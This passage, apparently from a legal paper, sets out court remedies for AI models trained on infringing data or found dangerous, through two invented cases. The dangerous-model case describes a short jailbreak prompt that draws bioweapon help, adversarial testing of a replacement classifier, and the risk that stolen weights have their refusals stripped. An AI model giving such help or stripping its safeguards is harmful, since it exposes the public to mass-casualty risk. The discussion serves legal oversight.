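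Claimants are most likely to resist the sealed-copy term. In the United States, section 503(b) gives the term some support because it allows "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing articles. In Germany, the stored weights would themselves be a copy under the Munich court's reasoning, so the custodian might need the owner's consent or a legal exception. In privacy cases, someone who obtained both the old and new models could compare them to recover what the developer had removed. A court might therefore shorten the two years or refuse access for research.

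### An invented copyright case

Suppose a developer knowingly downloaded 2,000 medical textbooks from a pirate site and trained a general chatbot on them. The books make up 300 million of the 10 trillion training tokens, or 0.003%. The chatbot sometimes recites 60-word passages. Three hundred clinics use it, and it earns $10 million a month.

The developer's culpability favours deletion, but the small share of data and the clinics' reliance favour a slower order. The monthly payment depends heavily on how the textbooks are valued, which is the problem that worries Kaminski. The publisher would receive $300 a month if it were paid by its share of the training tokens. If it were paid by the textbooks' share of the chatbot's value, it would receive $50,000, assuming that 5% of the chatbot's use is medical and the textbooks account for a tenth of its value there. A judge could avoid choosing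 between these methods by setting the payment at twice the price of a licence for similar books.

On day 200 the examiner reports that the replacement no longer reproduces the books but answers 2% of dangerous questions about drugs, up from 0.3% for the old model. The developer asks for 45 more days. The court can agree, because the examiner has measured the problem and the publisher is still being paid. Under a ninety-day deletion order, the clinics would have lost the old model before anyone had finished training the new one. If the fault remains after the extensions run out, the clinics move to the fallback, even if it is less capable.

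The publisher has to tolerate the old model for at least eight months, with a filter that will miss some paraphrases. That is a real harm, and it would be too great if the books were patients' records. The court should then set an earlier withdrawal date and rely on the fallback much sooner.

### An invented dangerous model

Suppose a company trains a model entirely on licensed data, so there is no unlawful gain to measure. Outside testers then find that a short prompt makes the model give expert help with a biological weapon in 7 of 20 attempts. Other available models give no comparable help. The court applies term 8, and the company must end access within six hours. That is a little longer than Anthropic took to comply with the export-control letter.

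At the hearing, the company proposes a new classifier. The court could require that 3,000 varied attempts by the examiner to get past it all fail, which would suggest a failure rate below about 0.1% for attacks of that kind. That rate may still be too high for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so the court could also limit access to vetted users. The company's hospital customers use the fallback in the meantime. Exempting them would be reasonable only if the exemption kept the dangerous ability out of reach.

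The sealed copy needs more caution here, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the trained refusals. The custodian could divide the decryption key among several people so that no one could open the file alone. If the company cannot make the model safe and researchers no longer need it, the court should order the last copy destroyed.

If the testers are wrong, or other models offer the same help, the hearing limits the unnecessary shutdown to about a week. If the company has already released the weights, the court can still order the company and any hosting sites within the court's jurisdiction to stop distributing them, but copies already downloaded will remain.
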